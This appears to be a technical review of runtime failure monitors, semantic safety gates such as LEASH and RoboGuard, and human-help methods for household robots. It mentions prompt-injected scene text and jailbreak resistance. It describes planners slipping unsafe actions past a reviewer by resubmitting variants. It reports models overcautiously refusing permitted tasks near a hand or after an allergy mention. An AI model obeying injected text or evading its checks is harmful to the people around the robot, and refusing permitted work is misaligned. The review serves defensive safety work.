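STAC's accuracy also depends on the policy. It worked well with the diffusion policies in Agia's tests, but when Bhardwaj and colleagues applied it to the VLA π0.5, its AUROC was 0.48. Seligmann and colleagues compared six scores on a large simulated benchmark, and STAC was the most accurate with the VLA X-VLA but the least accurate with π0.5. A published result for one policy is therefore weak evidence about another, so a designer should test several signals on recorded successes and failures of the policy the robot will use.

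### Detection rate and warning time

Even a monitor that catches every failure is of little use if its alarms come too late, so a comparison needs both the share of failures caught and the time of the alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues report both for 600 simulated runs of π0.5, with thresholds that allow 5% false alarms. SAFE is an older detector trained on activations from both successful and failed runs.

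| Monitor | Failures caught by halfway | By three-quarters | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE with memory of earlier activations | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| SAFE without that memory | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| Robometer | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer after further training | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The version of SAFE without memory caught the most failures overall, but very few by halfway through a run. The version with memory misses more failures but would probably be better for a robot carrying milk, where early detection matters. The probe performs respectably for a method trained without any examples of failure.

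On a real arm, the probe separated normal moments from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.78 over six tasks, the highest of the monitors tested. It scored 0.87 for stacking blocks but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where a failure can be a few stray beans that hardly change the image. The scores for individual tasks are unreliable, because each task had only 20 runs and the score for coffee beans rose to 0.84 when the probe had trained only on other tasks.

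Park and colleagues' detector gives earlier warnings. In simulated tasks with OpenVLA and π0, its alarms came, on average, 2% to 8% of the run's length before failure began. SAFE without memory was late in three of the four comparisons, in one case by 27% of the run. The new detector's balanced accuracy was 83% to 89% in these tests and 91% to 97% on a real arm, but it fell to 71% on unfamiliar simulated tasks with π0.5.

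Those results average over thresholds with false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, so they are not comparable with the table. At a 20% false-alarm rate, if the robot failed 1% of the time, fewer than one in 20 alarms would be correct even if the monitor caught every failure. Loose thresholds also make alarms look earlier, because some alarms in failed runs will be false alarms that happened to precede the failure. The surgical study avoids this by separately reporting alarms raised before the failure began.

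A small real-robot test of Sentinel shows the value of combining signals. A mobile robot tried to push a chair under a table, succeeding in ten runs and failing in ten. STAC caught eight of the failures, with an average alarm time of 9.8 seconds, and GPT-4o caught nine, with an average of 12.9 seconds. Together they caught all ten, with an average of 9.6 seconds and one false alarm. Sentinel detects failures as they happen, and Agia does not describe this as forecasting.

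### Confident failure and drift

A policy that does the wrong thing smoothly is the hardest for most monitors to catch. Agia tested Sentinel on simulated failures of this kind, in which the robot stalled or drifted away from the task. STAC caught 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. If someone asks for milk and the robot smoothly delivers orange juice, its action chunks agree with each other, the scene is familiar and the task is on schedule, so only a monitor that compares the result with the instruction can detect the mistake.

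Drift makes a working monitor unreliable without any visible fault. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, switching to a new task or a new version of the policy without signalling the change to the monitor. The monitor's average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Recalibration can't fix this, because moving the threshold changes the number of alarms but failed runs still score about the same as successful ones.

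Their remedy is to adjust the last layer of the monitor after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. This raised the AUROC to 0.66 after a switch. In the first ten runs after the switch, the updated monitor was no better than the unchanged one, but in runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71 against 0.51. Before the switch it did slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.62. The method is worth using if conditions change often and something reliable can label each outcome. A person can label outcomes in a laboratory, but a household robot might have to rely on a vision-language model, with the errors that *FailBench* found.

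The researchers also adjusted the threshold after each successful run. In simulation, this kept false alarms near the 10% target, but they rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together. Engineers can instead prepare for changes by training and calibrating the monitor on deliberately altered runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that this improves detection. However, the altered runs do not restore the conformal guarantee and may not help with unanticipated changes.

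### What the alarm triggers

An alarm is useful only if the robot can still do something about the failure. Jadhav and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful run would have ended, and their monitor did so in 48% of failures on a set of long simulated tasks. They note that even an early alarm may come too late for the robot to recover. If a cup will tip in half a second, a fallback controller can hold it still, but a person alerted by phone can't respond in time.

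Most of these studies measure only the alarms, not what happens after them. Seligmann and colleagues, for example, leave recovery to future work. Park and colleagues did test one response. At each decision, π0 generated several action chunks and the robot executed the one with the lowest failure score. Success on simulated tasks rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. The gain is modest, but the method needs no human help or retraining, and a false alarm does little harm because the robot just executes a different chunk.

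The right response depends on the signal, and a robot that makes the same emergency stop for every alarm will often stand still mid-task. If the chunks disagree, the robot can slow down or hold still while the policy settles. If progress has stopped, another attempt at the same grasp will probably fail too, so the robot should move the camera, ask its planner for a different step or call a person. If the scene is unfamiliar but the task is going well, recording the event for engineers may be enough.

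## Checking whether an action is harmful in its context

A robot can carry a cup of milk to the table smoothly, on schedule and without hitting anything, yet pass it over a power strip on the way. A runtime monitor would not raise an alarm, because the task is going well. The path would also pass a distance check if the cup stayed 30 centimetres above everything on the worktop. The path is dangerous because milk could spill from the open cup onto the live power strip. The same path would be fine if the cup had a tight lid.

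Semantic review has to account for an action's context. Designers can write principles into the task-planning model's prompt, turn rules into logic for a program to check, or have a second model approve each action. Many systems combine these methods.

### Principles in the prompt

A set of written principles for a robot is often called a constitution. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) gave a model a constitution, an image, a description of the situation and an instruction, and asked it whether the instruction broke a rule. In one example, the instruction was for a robot cook to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro identified the violation, cited the rule about fire and electricity, and suggested turning the stove off first.

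People who write rules by hand overlook many hazards, so the researchers generated rules from data. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as placing a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edited the photograph to match. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules forbidding the bad ones. The same process produced much of ASIMOV, a benchmark for semantic safety that also draws on hospital injury reports.

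With the best generated constitution, the model's judgments matched people's in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or no constitution. Automatic amendment, in which a model revises rules to handle difficult cases, raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. The benchmark covers undesirable instructions, not only ones that would injure someone, so some disagreements may be matters of taste. The model is also old, so the results are more useful for comparing constitutions than for judging current models.

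A short constitution leaves more to the model's judgment, but Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, detailed one holds up better when the model is compromised. Designers can also make rules more precise with numeric thresholds. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) gives a planner rules such as limiting speed to 30% when a person is within one metre. The planner receives the rules once, at the start. Because a prompt cannot force a model to follow it, a separate monitor is needed to check whether the planner complies.

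### Whether models recognise danger

A rule about spills helps only if the model notices that a spill is possible. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark to test whether models recognize such risks. On 319 written scenarios based on emergency-room reports, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. Judging how a proposed action would change the risk was harder, and the best accuracy was 74%.

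Accuracy also fell when the models had to recognise risks in video instead of text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The videos were generated clips of safe situations becoming unsafe, and the models had to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers more than a metre in that time. The models judged finished clips, so the test did not count the time they would need to decide on a working robot.

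A third set of 164 images came with limits on what the robot could do, such as a maximum weight. The models had to point to objects the robot could handle safely, but they broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind's reasoning model for robots, scored 97.9% for following safety instructions and 93.0% for detecting people within a metre. Its predecessor from April 2026 scored 47.2% and 51.1%. Claude Opus 5, a general model, scored 95.9% for following instructions but only 77.1% for detecting people.

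Google DeepMind introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the model. Parada explains that it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Utomo points out that the launch announcement gave no scores for it. The published improvements are therefore better evidence that ER 2 can recognise a hazard than that it will refuse a dangerous action while running a robot.

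A model can know a safety rule and still break it because it has misread the scene. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence of this from tests of five Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the researchers described the situations in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. The smallest model mentioned, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so this rate does not predict how often it would happen in a home.

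### Rules that a program checks

If the rules are in logic, a program can apply them the same way every time. A rule against the robot's path over the power strip could be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{holding open liquid} \wedge \text{above electrical device}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". The program goes through the plan step by step, works out which facts would be true after each step, and rejects the plan if both facts are ever true together.

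A general safety principle has to be turned into rules about the objects in a particular room. RoboGuard, from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, uses a separate language model to do this. The model receives general safety rules and a map of nearby objects, and writes specific rules in temporal logic, which can express "always", "never" and "until". A second program compares the robot's plan with these rules. If they conflict, it looks for a plan that obeys the rules and stays as close as possible to the original. In tests with deliberately manipulated planners, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

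*RoboSafe* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) writes its checks as short pieces of code. Before an action, it checks the current scene for risks. It also reviews recent actions to find anything the robot should have done by now but hasn't, such as turning off a stove. Checking only the next action would miss these harmful omissions.

VIRF, a 2026 system, uses a logic program to give the planner the reason an action is dangerous, so that the planner can revise its plan. On household safety tasks, VIRF took no hazardous actions and achieved 77.3% of the goals. The goal rate matters because a robot that never moved would also take no hazardous actions.

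VIRF's result of zero depends on the rules covering the hazards in the test, the facts being true, and the robot's actions having the effects that the program expects. If the camera misses the power strip, the program finds no violation of the rule about liquids and approves the path. A zero in a test therefore does not guarantee a zero in a kitchen where the robot has to identify the objects itself.

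Designers can reduce this risk by changing what the program assumes about missing facts. Many planners treat any unlisted fact as false, so they assume that an undetected power strip is not there. A cautious program would instead require positive evidence that the surface below the cup is clear. The robot would then take more pictures and refuse more often, which is reasonable when it is carrying hot oil but probably not when it is carrying a sponge.

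### LEASH's three gates

A second model can judge hazards that nobody has written as logical rules. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three checks, called gates, around a general-purpose model that controls a robot arm. The task gate reviews the instruction before planning starts. The action gate reviews each movement or skill that the planner proposes. The commit gate pauses a long skill just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something, which can be impossible to undo.

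Each gate asks a "decision model", which answers a fixed question with a score instead of writing text. For the action gate the score is

$$s = D(u, o_t, \bar{h}_t, a_t; \mathcal{P}),$$

where $u$ is the user's instruction, $o_t$ is the current camera images and robot state, $\bar{h}_t$ is a short history of executed actions, $a_t$ is the proposed action and $\mathcal{P}$ is a written safety policy. The score runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The gate approves the action if the score is above 0.5. The commit gate's threshold is 0.3, so it is easier to pass.

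Suppose the planner proposes carrying the milk straight across the power strip and the score is 0.2. The action gate blocks the movement, and the planner takes a new picture and proposes a detour. Of the gates, only the task gate can end the task. The researchers let the planner make any later decision to stop because the decision models are fast but reason poorly.

The first reviewer tested was GPT-6 Luna, a general model. It took about 20 seconds per gate call, and a task needed at least ten calls, so it would have added about 200 seconds or more to runs that averaged 245 seconds without gates. In later measurements, Luna took about 12 seconds per call, while Jev, the decision model chosen instead, took 1.5 to 2 seconds. LEASH lengthened the average simulated run by four seconds for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol together. Ten calls to Jev would take 15 to 20 seconds, but the average increase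 was smaller, probably in part because a refused task ends early.

### RoboRisk

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical arm.

| Category | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful task | 29 | 3 | The user asks the robot to put a phone in water |
| Plan that needs repair | 21 | 4 | A laptop lies between a cup and its coaster |
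| Hazard during execution | 15 | 2 | A cat jumps into the basket that the robot is about to use |
| Injected instruction | 12 | 2 | Text in the scene tells the robot to do something dangerous |
| Memory | 15 | 2 | The user asks for a pan that was on the heat a moment ago |

People reviewed the runs and counted potential harm as harm. Carrying milk over a phone counts even if nothing spills, and so does picking up a dangerous object that the robot should have refused to touch. A safe success means completing a safe task without harm, or refusing or stopping when that is the right response. A run that is harmless but unfinished counts as neither harm nor a safe success. The harm rates are therefore much higher than the rates of actual damage, but they measure how often the robot took risks it should have avoided.

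| Planner | Setting | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 11.23% | 0% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulation | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Physical arm | 15.38% | 0% | 69.23% | 84.62% |
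| GPT-6.1 Sol | Physical arm | 38.46% | 0% | 46.15% | 84.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Physical arm | 15.38% | 0% | 61.54% | 84.62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Physical arm | 23.08% | 0% | 53.85% | 84.62% |
| Grok 4.7 | Physical arm | 76.92% | 38.46% | 23.08% | 53.85% |

Without LEASH, harm rates ranged from 9.06% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 76.92% for Grok 4.7 on the physical arm. In one physical task, the arm had to put a cup of milk in a basket, and a power strip was in the way. Astra carried the milk over the strip when it ran without LEASH, but completed the task safely with LEASH.

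The simulated results are stronger evidence than the physical ones, because each planner made 276 simulated runs with LEASH and 276 without, but only 13 physical runs per condition. If the simulated runs were independent, a planner that caused no harm in 276 of them would be unlikely to have a true rate of harm above about 1.1%. They were not fully independent, since the 92 tasks are variations on 19 basic ones. No harm in 13 physical runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%.

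With LEASH, Astra's safe success rate rose slightly, but all of the gain came from refusing harmful tasks, where safe successes rose from 77 to 87 of 87 runs. In the other four categories combined, they fell from 141 to 136 of 189. The loss was in the memory tasks, where they fell from 30 to 22 of 45. LEASH might therefore make Astra slightly less useful to a household that rarely asks for anything harmful, though also much less likely to carry a drink over electronics.

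### What LEASH did not fix

LEASH roughly halved Grok's harm rate, but Grok still caused harm in five of 13 runs. Part of the remaining harm from Grok and Luna came from unstable movement. Both models struck the table in physical trials, and Grok also hit the wrist camera. A semantic gate can't prevent harm when the planner proposes a sensible movement but the robot executes it badly. The robot also needs a safety filter that limits force and speed.

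LEASH did not reduce Gemini 4 Argon's harm rate on simulated hazards that appeared during execution. The rate was 17.78% without LEASH and 20.00% with it, a difference of one run. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of Argon's remaining harm to the model not following the policy. LEASH can also miss these hazards because a hand can enter the basket after the action gate has approved the movement, and the commit gate reviews only releases and pours.

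The gap would be larger if a VLA carried out "put the cup in the basket" as a single skill. The commit gate would check only the release, after the milk had passed over the power strip. To make the route safer, the system would need either the VLA's planned path to check, or a filter that keeps open liquids away from electrical devices throughout the skill.

A planner that keeps proposing new actions can also get an unsafe one past the gate. If the gate wrongly approves one unsafe action in ten and its errors are independent, a planner that proposes five different unsafe actions has a 41% chance of getting at least one approved. LEASH instructs the planner not to resubmit an unchanged action, but a weak planner can still submit a slightly different one. With Luna as the planner, 25 to 33 unsafe actions passed the action gate, depending on the reviewer.

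Zhu and colleagues report that the action and commit gates were 98% to 100% accurate, but this figure covers only actions that the gates approved and the robot carried out, so it leaves out safe actions that the gates blocked. A gate that approved everything would also score close to 100% if the planner rarely proposed anything unsafe. The task gate is a better test of the reviewer's ability because the researchers knew which instructions were harmful. In simulation, Jev blocked only about 52% of the harmful instructions.

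### Caution near people

In two of the four physical tasks whose plans needed repair, a mannequin's hand, standing in for a person's, was on the table from the start. The robot had to move a silicone cleaver around the hand in one task and place a small silicone knife close to it in the other. Astra, Sol, Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 completed neither task, with or without LEASH. In most runs they did not attempt the manipulation, although Astra had succeeded safely in 30 of 36 simulated runs of similar tasks.

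When asked why, the models gave the cameras' accuracy and calibration as reasons. But the same models started work at once when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip and left the cameras unchanged. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models too cautious when a person appears in a real image.

A robot with a poorly calibrated camera can reasonably refuse to move a cleaver near a hand, so these refusals are not clearly mistakes. But a household robot that stops whenever someone is at the table is little use for tasks such as serving milk. The Dream API, a commercial service that controls robots directly, is overcautious in a wider range of situations. It caused no harm in 39 simulated runs, but its safe success rate was only 28.2%. In one case, it refused to put a plate on a placemat after the user had mentioned a peanut allergy.

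### Errors that planner and reviewer share

LEASH's planner and gates all use the same written policy. This keeps the planner from wasting time on actions that the gates will reject, but a hazard missing from the policy may get past all of them. The policy's 13 rules closely match the RoboRisk benchmark. One forbids carrying open liquids over objects that moisture would damage, which is what the milk tasks test. Others cover allergies, medication limits, hot tools and hazards to infants, which are also subjects of RoboRisk tasks. The experiments show that LEASH works on hazards its policy covers, but they provide much less evidence about hazards that nobody anticipated.

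Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy and the gates separately, and the planners without LEASH received no policy. One comparison suggests that the policy text is important. With OpenAI's Decisions API as the reviewer, the task gate blocked only 4 of 87 harmful tasks, yet Astra caused no harm in any of the 87, compared with 10 without LEASH. The later gates may have stopped some actions, but most of the improvement probably came from Astra reading the policy and refusing by itself. A designer could get much of this benefit by adding the policy to the prompt, though a weaker planner that ignores the policy would still need the gates.

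The planner and reviewer also share camera images. On the physical arm, Jev's accuracy at the task gate fell from 81% to 73% with Astra, which the researchers attribute to poorer images. If glare hides the power strip, the planner may choose the direct path and the reviewer may approve it. A second camera might help, but a different model would not if it received the same image.

The evidence on pairing similar models is limited but encouraging. When GPT-6 Luna reviewed Astra's actions, no harm occurred in 276 simulated runs, and the safe success rate was 88.41%, the highest in the study. Luna was the worst planner in simulation but was more accurate at the task gate than either decision model. A model can therefore be useful for reviewing tasks that it performs badly, which supports the idea that a safeguard has an easier job than the robot policy. The result does not rule out shared blind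 spots, because both models had the safety policy's list of hazards. Engineers could test for these by deleting one rule from the safety policy, running the matching tasks, and counting the dangerous actions that the planner proposes and the reviewer approves.

Shared weaknesses matter more when someone is trying to manipulate the robot, because an input that misleads the planner may also mislead a similar reviewer. RoboGuard reduces this risk by keeping the user's instruction away from the model that writes its rules. Resistance to such attacks is improving, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts. But the same model caused harm in 9.06% of simulated RoboRisk runs, nearly always without any attacker. Ordinary misjudgments are therefore probably a more common danger for a household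 robot than attacks.

A designer could protect the power strip by combining checks that fail for different reasons. The planner would read the policy and usually choose a detour. A separate detector, trained on other data and using a second camera, would mark electrical devices on a map, and a program would reject any path that takes an open cup over them. A reviewing model would check for hazards the map does not cover, such as a paper bag on a hot stove. The robot could still spill milk on a power strip hidden under a tea towel, because none of these checks has information about the hidden strip.

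## Asking people for help and learning from their corrections

A robot's checks may miss a power strip hidden under a tea towel, but the person who put the towel there could warn the robot if it asked. People can also take control of a robot or show it how to do something it gets wrong. All of this takes their time, so a robot that asks too often saves its owner little work.

### Four roles for a person

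A designer who wants a robot to "ask a human" has to decide what the person will do. The person might approve or refuse an action the robot has already chosen, such as switching on the hob, or resolve an ambiguity by telling the robot which of several reasonable actions they want. They might also take over and move the robot by remote control, or teach it by supplying commands or judgments that engineers use to train the policy.

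These are rough estimates for a kitchen robot:

| Role | Time to respond | Attention needed | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving permission | Seconds to minutes | Brief, but the person must understand the risk | The robot does not act |
| Resolving ambiguity | Seconds to minutes | Brief, and the person only has to know what they want | The robot waits |
| Taking over | Under a second if the robot is moving dangerously, minutes if it has stopped safely | Constant watching in the first case, full attention while steering in both | A fallback controller has to keep the robot safe |
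| Teaching | Immediate for live corrections, days for labelling recordings | Full attention during corrections | The policy does not improve |

Taking over a moving robot is by far the most demanding role, so designers should avoid depending on it. Robotaxi companies mostly avoid it. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress its remote staff had never driven its cars on US roads. Some of them can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo said this had happened only in training.

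### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the best-known method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

A language model receives the instruction and a list of the objects, and writes four possible next steps. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and gives all five back to the model as a multiple-choice question with lettered answers. Each option's score is the probability that the model assigns to its letter. The method scores letters instead of whole sentences because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities regardless of content. The program discards every option that scores below a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person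 to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the robot receives one of two requests:

| Option | "Bring me the milk" | "Bring me the oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| A. Fetch the cow's milk | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| B. Fetch the oat milk | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| C. Fetch the baby's bottle | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| D. Fetch the coffee creamer | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.03 | 0.02 |

After the vaguer request, A and B remain, so the robot asks which milk the person wants. After the more precise request, only B remains, so the robot fetches it. With a threshold of 0.35, the robot would have fetched cow's milk without asking, even after the vaguer request.

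Engineers set the threshold with the same conformal method they use for runtime monitors, applying it to the scores of the correct options in scenarios that people have labelled. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label. With a target of 85%, the threshold should keep the correct option in at least 85% of new scenarios like the labelled ones.

On a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of scenarios. A simpler method that used the model's raw scores had to ask in 81% to reach the same planning accuracy. Across their experiments, Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. They deliberately chose ambiguous scenarios, so a household robot would probably ask much less often.

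The guarantee still holds with a weak language model, but the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E whatever the options were, and the robot using it needed help in 86% of the kitchen scenarios. A guaranteed success rate is therefore not much use to a designer without the help rate.

The guarantee also assumes that the list of objects is right, that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever they choose. The last assumption often failed in the kitchen, where KnowNo chose a correct step in 87% of scenarios but the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

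### An unclear request or a missing skill

Asking a person which milk to fetch doesn't help if the robot can't grip either carton. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) extended KnowNo to cover this case in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. In their method, the options come from the policy itself, not from a language model's guesses about what the robot could do.

The policy proposes ten different sequences of actions. A world model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results in words, for example "the robot places the cup in the left bin". A program merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". A second model scores the options, and a calibrated threshold removes the unlikely ones, as in KnowNo. If one sequence remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the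 policy probably lacks the skill, and the robot asks a person to correct its movements.

The scoring model tended to be overconfident. When someone asked for a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side" and all ten proposals used the right-hand hole, it chose that hole, even though the person might have been left-handed. This overconfidence decreased when the model first listed what the person might mean, with a probability for each, before scoring the options.

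In a test of the system, a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. With ambiguous instructions, the policy alone succeeded in 35% of trials. An older system that picked among proposals without calibration or questions reached 50%, and asking questions raised this to 65%. Retraining on people's corrections raised it to 80%. Each condition had only 20 trials, so each 15-point gain is a difference of three trials.

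In the cup task, people controlled the robot for 6% of the time steps under the new system. Under two older schemes, the figure was 10% when a person watched every run and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. The comparison slightly favours the new system, because Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single time step, although reading and answering one takes longer. The new system also relies on the world model predicting correctly. If the model wrongly predicts that the cup will land in the bin, the robot may act when it should have asked.

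### How many robots one person can help

Suppose a company runs 20 robots, each robot asks for help three times an hour, and a person needs two minutes to handle each request. Handling the requests then takes 120 minutes of work every hour, which would keep two people busy without breaks.

Two people are also too few, because requests do not arrive evenly. When several come at once, a backlog forms that the staff have no spare time to clear. It stops growing only because waiting robots don't make new requests. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives the delay for larger teams. With three people, 44% of requests would have to wait, the average delay over all requests would be 53 seconds, and each robot would spend almost nine minutes of every hour waiting or receiving help. With four people, 17% of requests would have to wait and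 the average delay would fall to 10 seconds.

Real requests also tend to come in clusters. If the lights go out in a warehouse or an update introduces a fault, all 20 robots may ask for help within a minute.

In simulations in *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), one person supervising 100 robots could not reset them as fast as they violated their constraints. The person therefore did almost nothing but resets, and the robots stood idle for long periods. Ten people gave the most benefit per unit of human effort, although larger teams achieved more successes in total.

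Waymo's staffing suggests how rarely robots must ask for help if remote assistance is to be cheap. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took two minutes and the assistants never paused, they could handle 0.7 requests per car per hour. The robots in the example ask more than four times as often.

A household robot usually has only one helper, its owner, who is busy with something else. If the robot asks for help three times an hour and each request takes two minutes, the owner loses only six minutes. But being interrupted every 20 minutes could easily annoy the owner more than doing a chore like fetching milk themselves.

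### Slow takeovers and approval by habit

A remote operator has to notice an alert, open the camera view and understand the scene before taking control. That is often too slow to prevent an accident, so the robot has to make itself safe first and rely on the operator only to help it resume work.

Some robots cannot always stop safely. A humanoid holding something, or standing on a slippery floor, may be unable to return safely to a neutral standing position. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) describes PRISM, a monitor that uses simulations to learn when a humanoid can stop safely. PRISM alerts the operator when the robot may not be able to stop safely, for instance when the robot is approaching a conveyor belt with a worker nearby. The operator can then move the robot somewhere less risky before anything goes wrong.

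The connection to remote staff adds its own delay. An inquiry by Senator Markey's office into seven American operators of self-driving vehicles found that this delay varied between companies, apparently because each sets its own limit for what is safe. All seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. A robot should put a person's answer through the same safety filter and semantic review as its own decisions, because people make mistakes too, especially when they see the scene only through a camera.

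It is harder to detect when an operator approves requests out of habit. Suppose an operator handles 30 requests an hour, and one in 100 is unsafe. An unsafe request would arrive about once every three hours, and after dozens of harmless ones the operator may press "yes" without reading it. If habit makes the operator miss half of the unsafe requests, the log will still record human approval for every action. The KnowNo experiments do not measure how common this is, because Ren and colleagues assumed that people always answer correctly.

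Designers can reduce reflexive approval by having the robot ask for permission only when the answer could plausibly be no. The robot can also ask questions that a person cannot answer by reflex. For example, it can ask "Is there anything under the tea towel?" instead of "May I put the cup down?" so that the owner thinks about the towel. A company can measure the habit by occasionally inserting a clearly unsafe staged request and counting how often operators refuse it.

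### Turning corrections into training data

When a person takes over, the robot can record what they do and learn from it. Engineers usually call this human-gated DAgger, because a person watching the robot decides when to take control.

Suppose a robot starts to tip a cup and the operator takes over to level it. The recording pairs an image of a tipping cup with the command that fixes it, which the original demonstrations lacked. Engineers then train the policy to produce the operator's command in that situation. They usually leave out the policy's own commands from the same run, because those caused the cup to tip. Some methods also treat the takeover as a sign that the moments just before it were bad. In one comparison, *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) gave those moments a negative reward and the operator's corrections a positive one.

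Short corrections are generally the most useful. *Fleet-DAgger* notes that the longer a person intervenes, the more they steer the robot through situations they created themselves, so the data become more like ordinary demonstrations.

In *π\*0.6*, a Physical Intelligence paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out three limits of teaching by correction: a person taking over disrupts the robot's movement, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to make the robot faster. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and reinforcement learning to refine everything else.

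The method trains a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If it predicts 100 steps and then, 50 steps later, predicts 30, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, so those actions have an advantage of +20. If the second prediction is 90, the advantage is −40. A program labels each action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task and "negative" otherwise, but it always labels human corrections "positive". The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is deployed, the policy always receives the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that saved time in the training data and can learn from failed runs without copying them.

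After the model learned from its own attempts, its successes per hour more than doubled and its failure rate roughly halved on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. Without any corrections, the robot also improved at folding T-shirts and shorts, completing about 50% more per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts each.

### Learning from the robots' own runs

If robots can improve from their own attempts, a fleet can learn faster than the number of people available to correct it would otherwise allow. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with up to 96 two-armed robots. The policies learned first from demonstrations, then from corrections, and finally from the robots' own successful runs. In the last stage, people only labelled each run as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger.

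The method uses failed runs to choose which parts of successful runs to emphasize in training. When a run fails, a program takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end and searches the successful runs for the ten most similar moments. Training then uses those moments, plus about a second before and after each, more often than the rest. In a test with 16 robots, the success rate for packaging a phone was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% when training used all successful runs equally. The search might find the wrong moments if the cause of a failure came much earlier, such as a poor grip ten seconds before the drop.

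The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not contributed training data.

| Task | Robots in the last stage | Success after corrections | Success after learning from own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

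Averaged over the five tasks, the policies' success rate rose from 36.3% after demonstrations to 81.0% after corrections. This was roughly the same as the rate for people steering the robots by remote control, who succeeded in about 81% of attempts. Copying only successful runs let the policies do better than people, with a success rate of 97.3% by the end.

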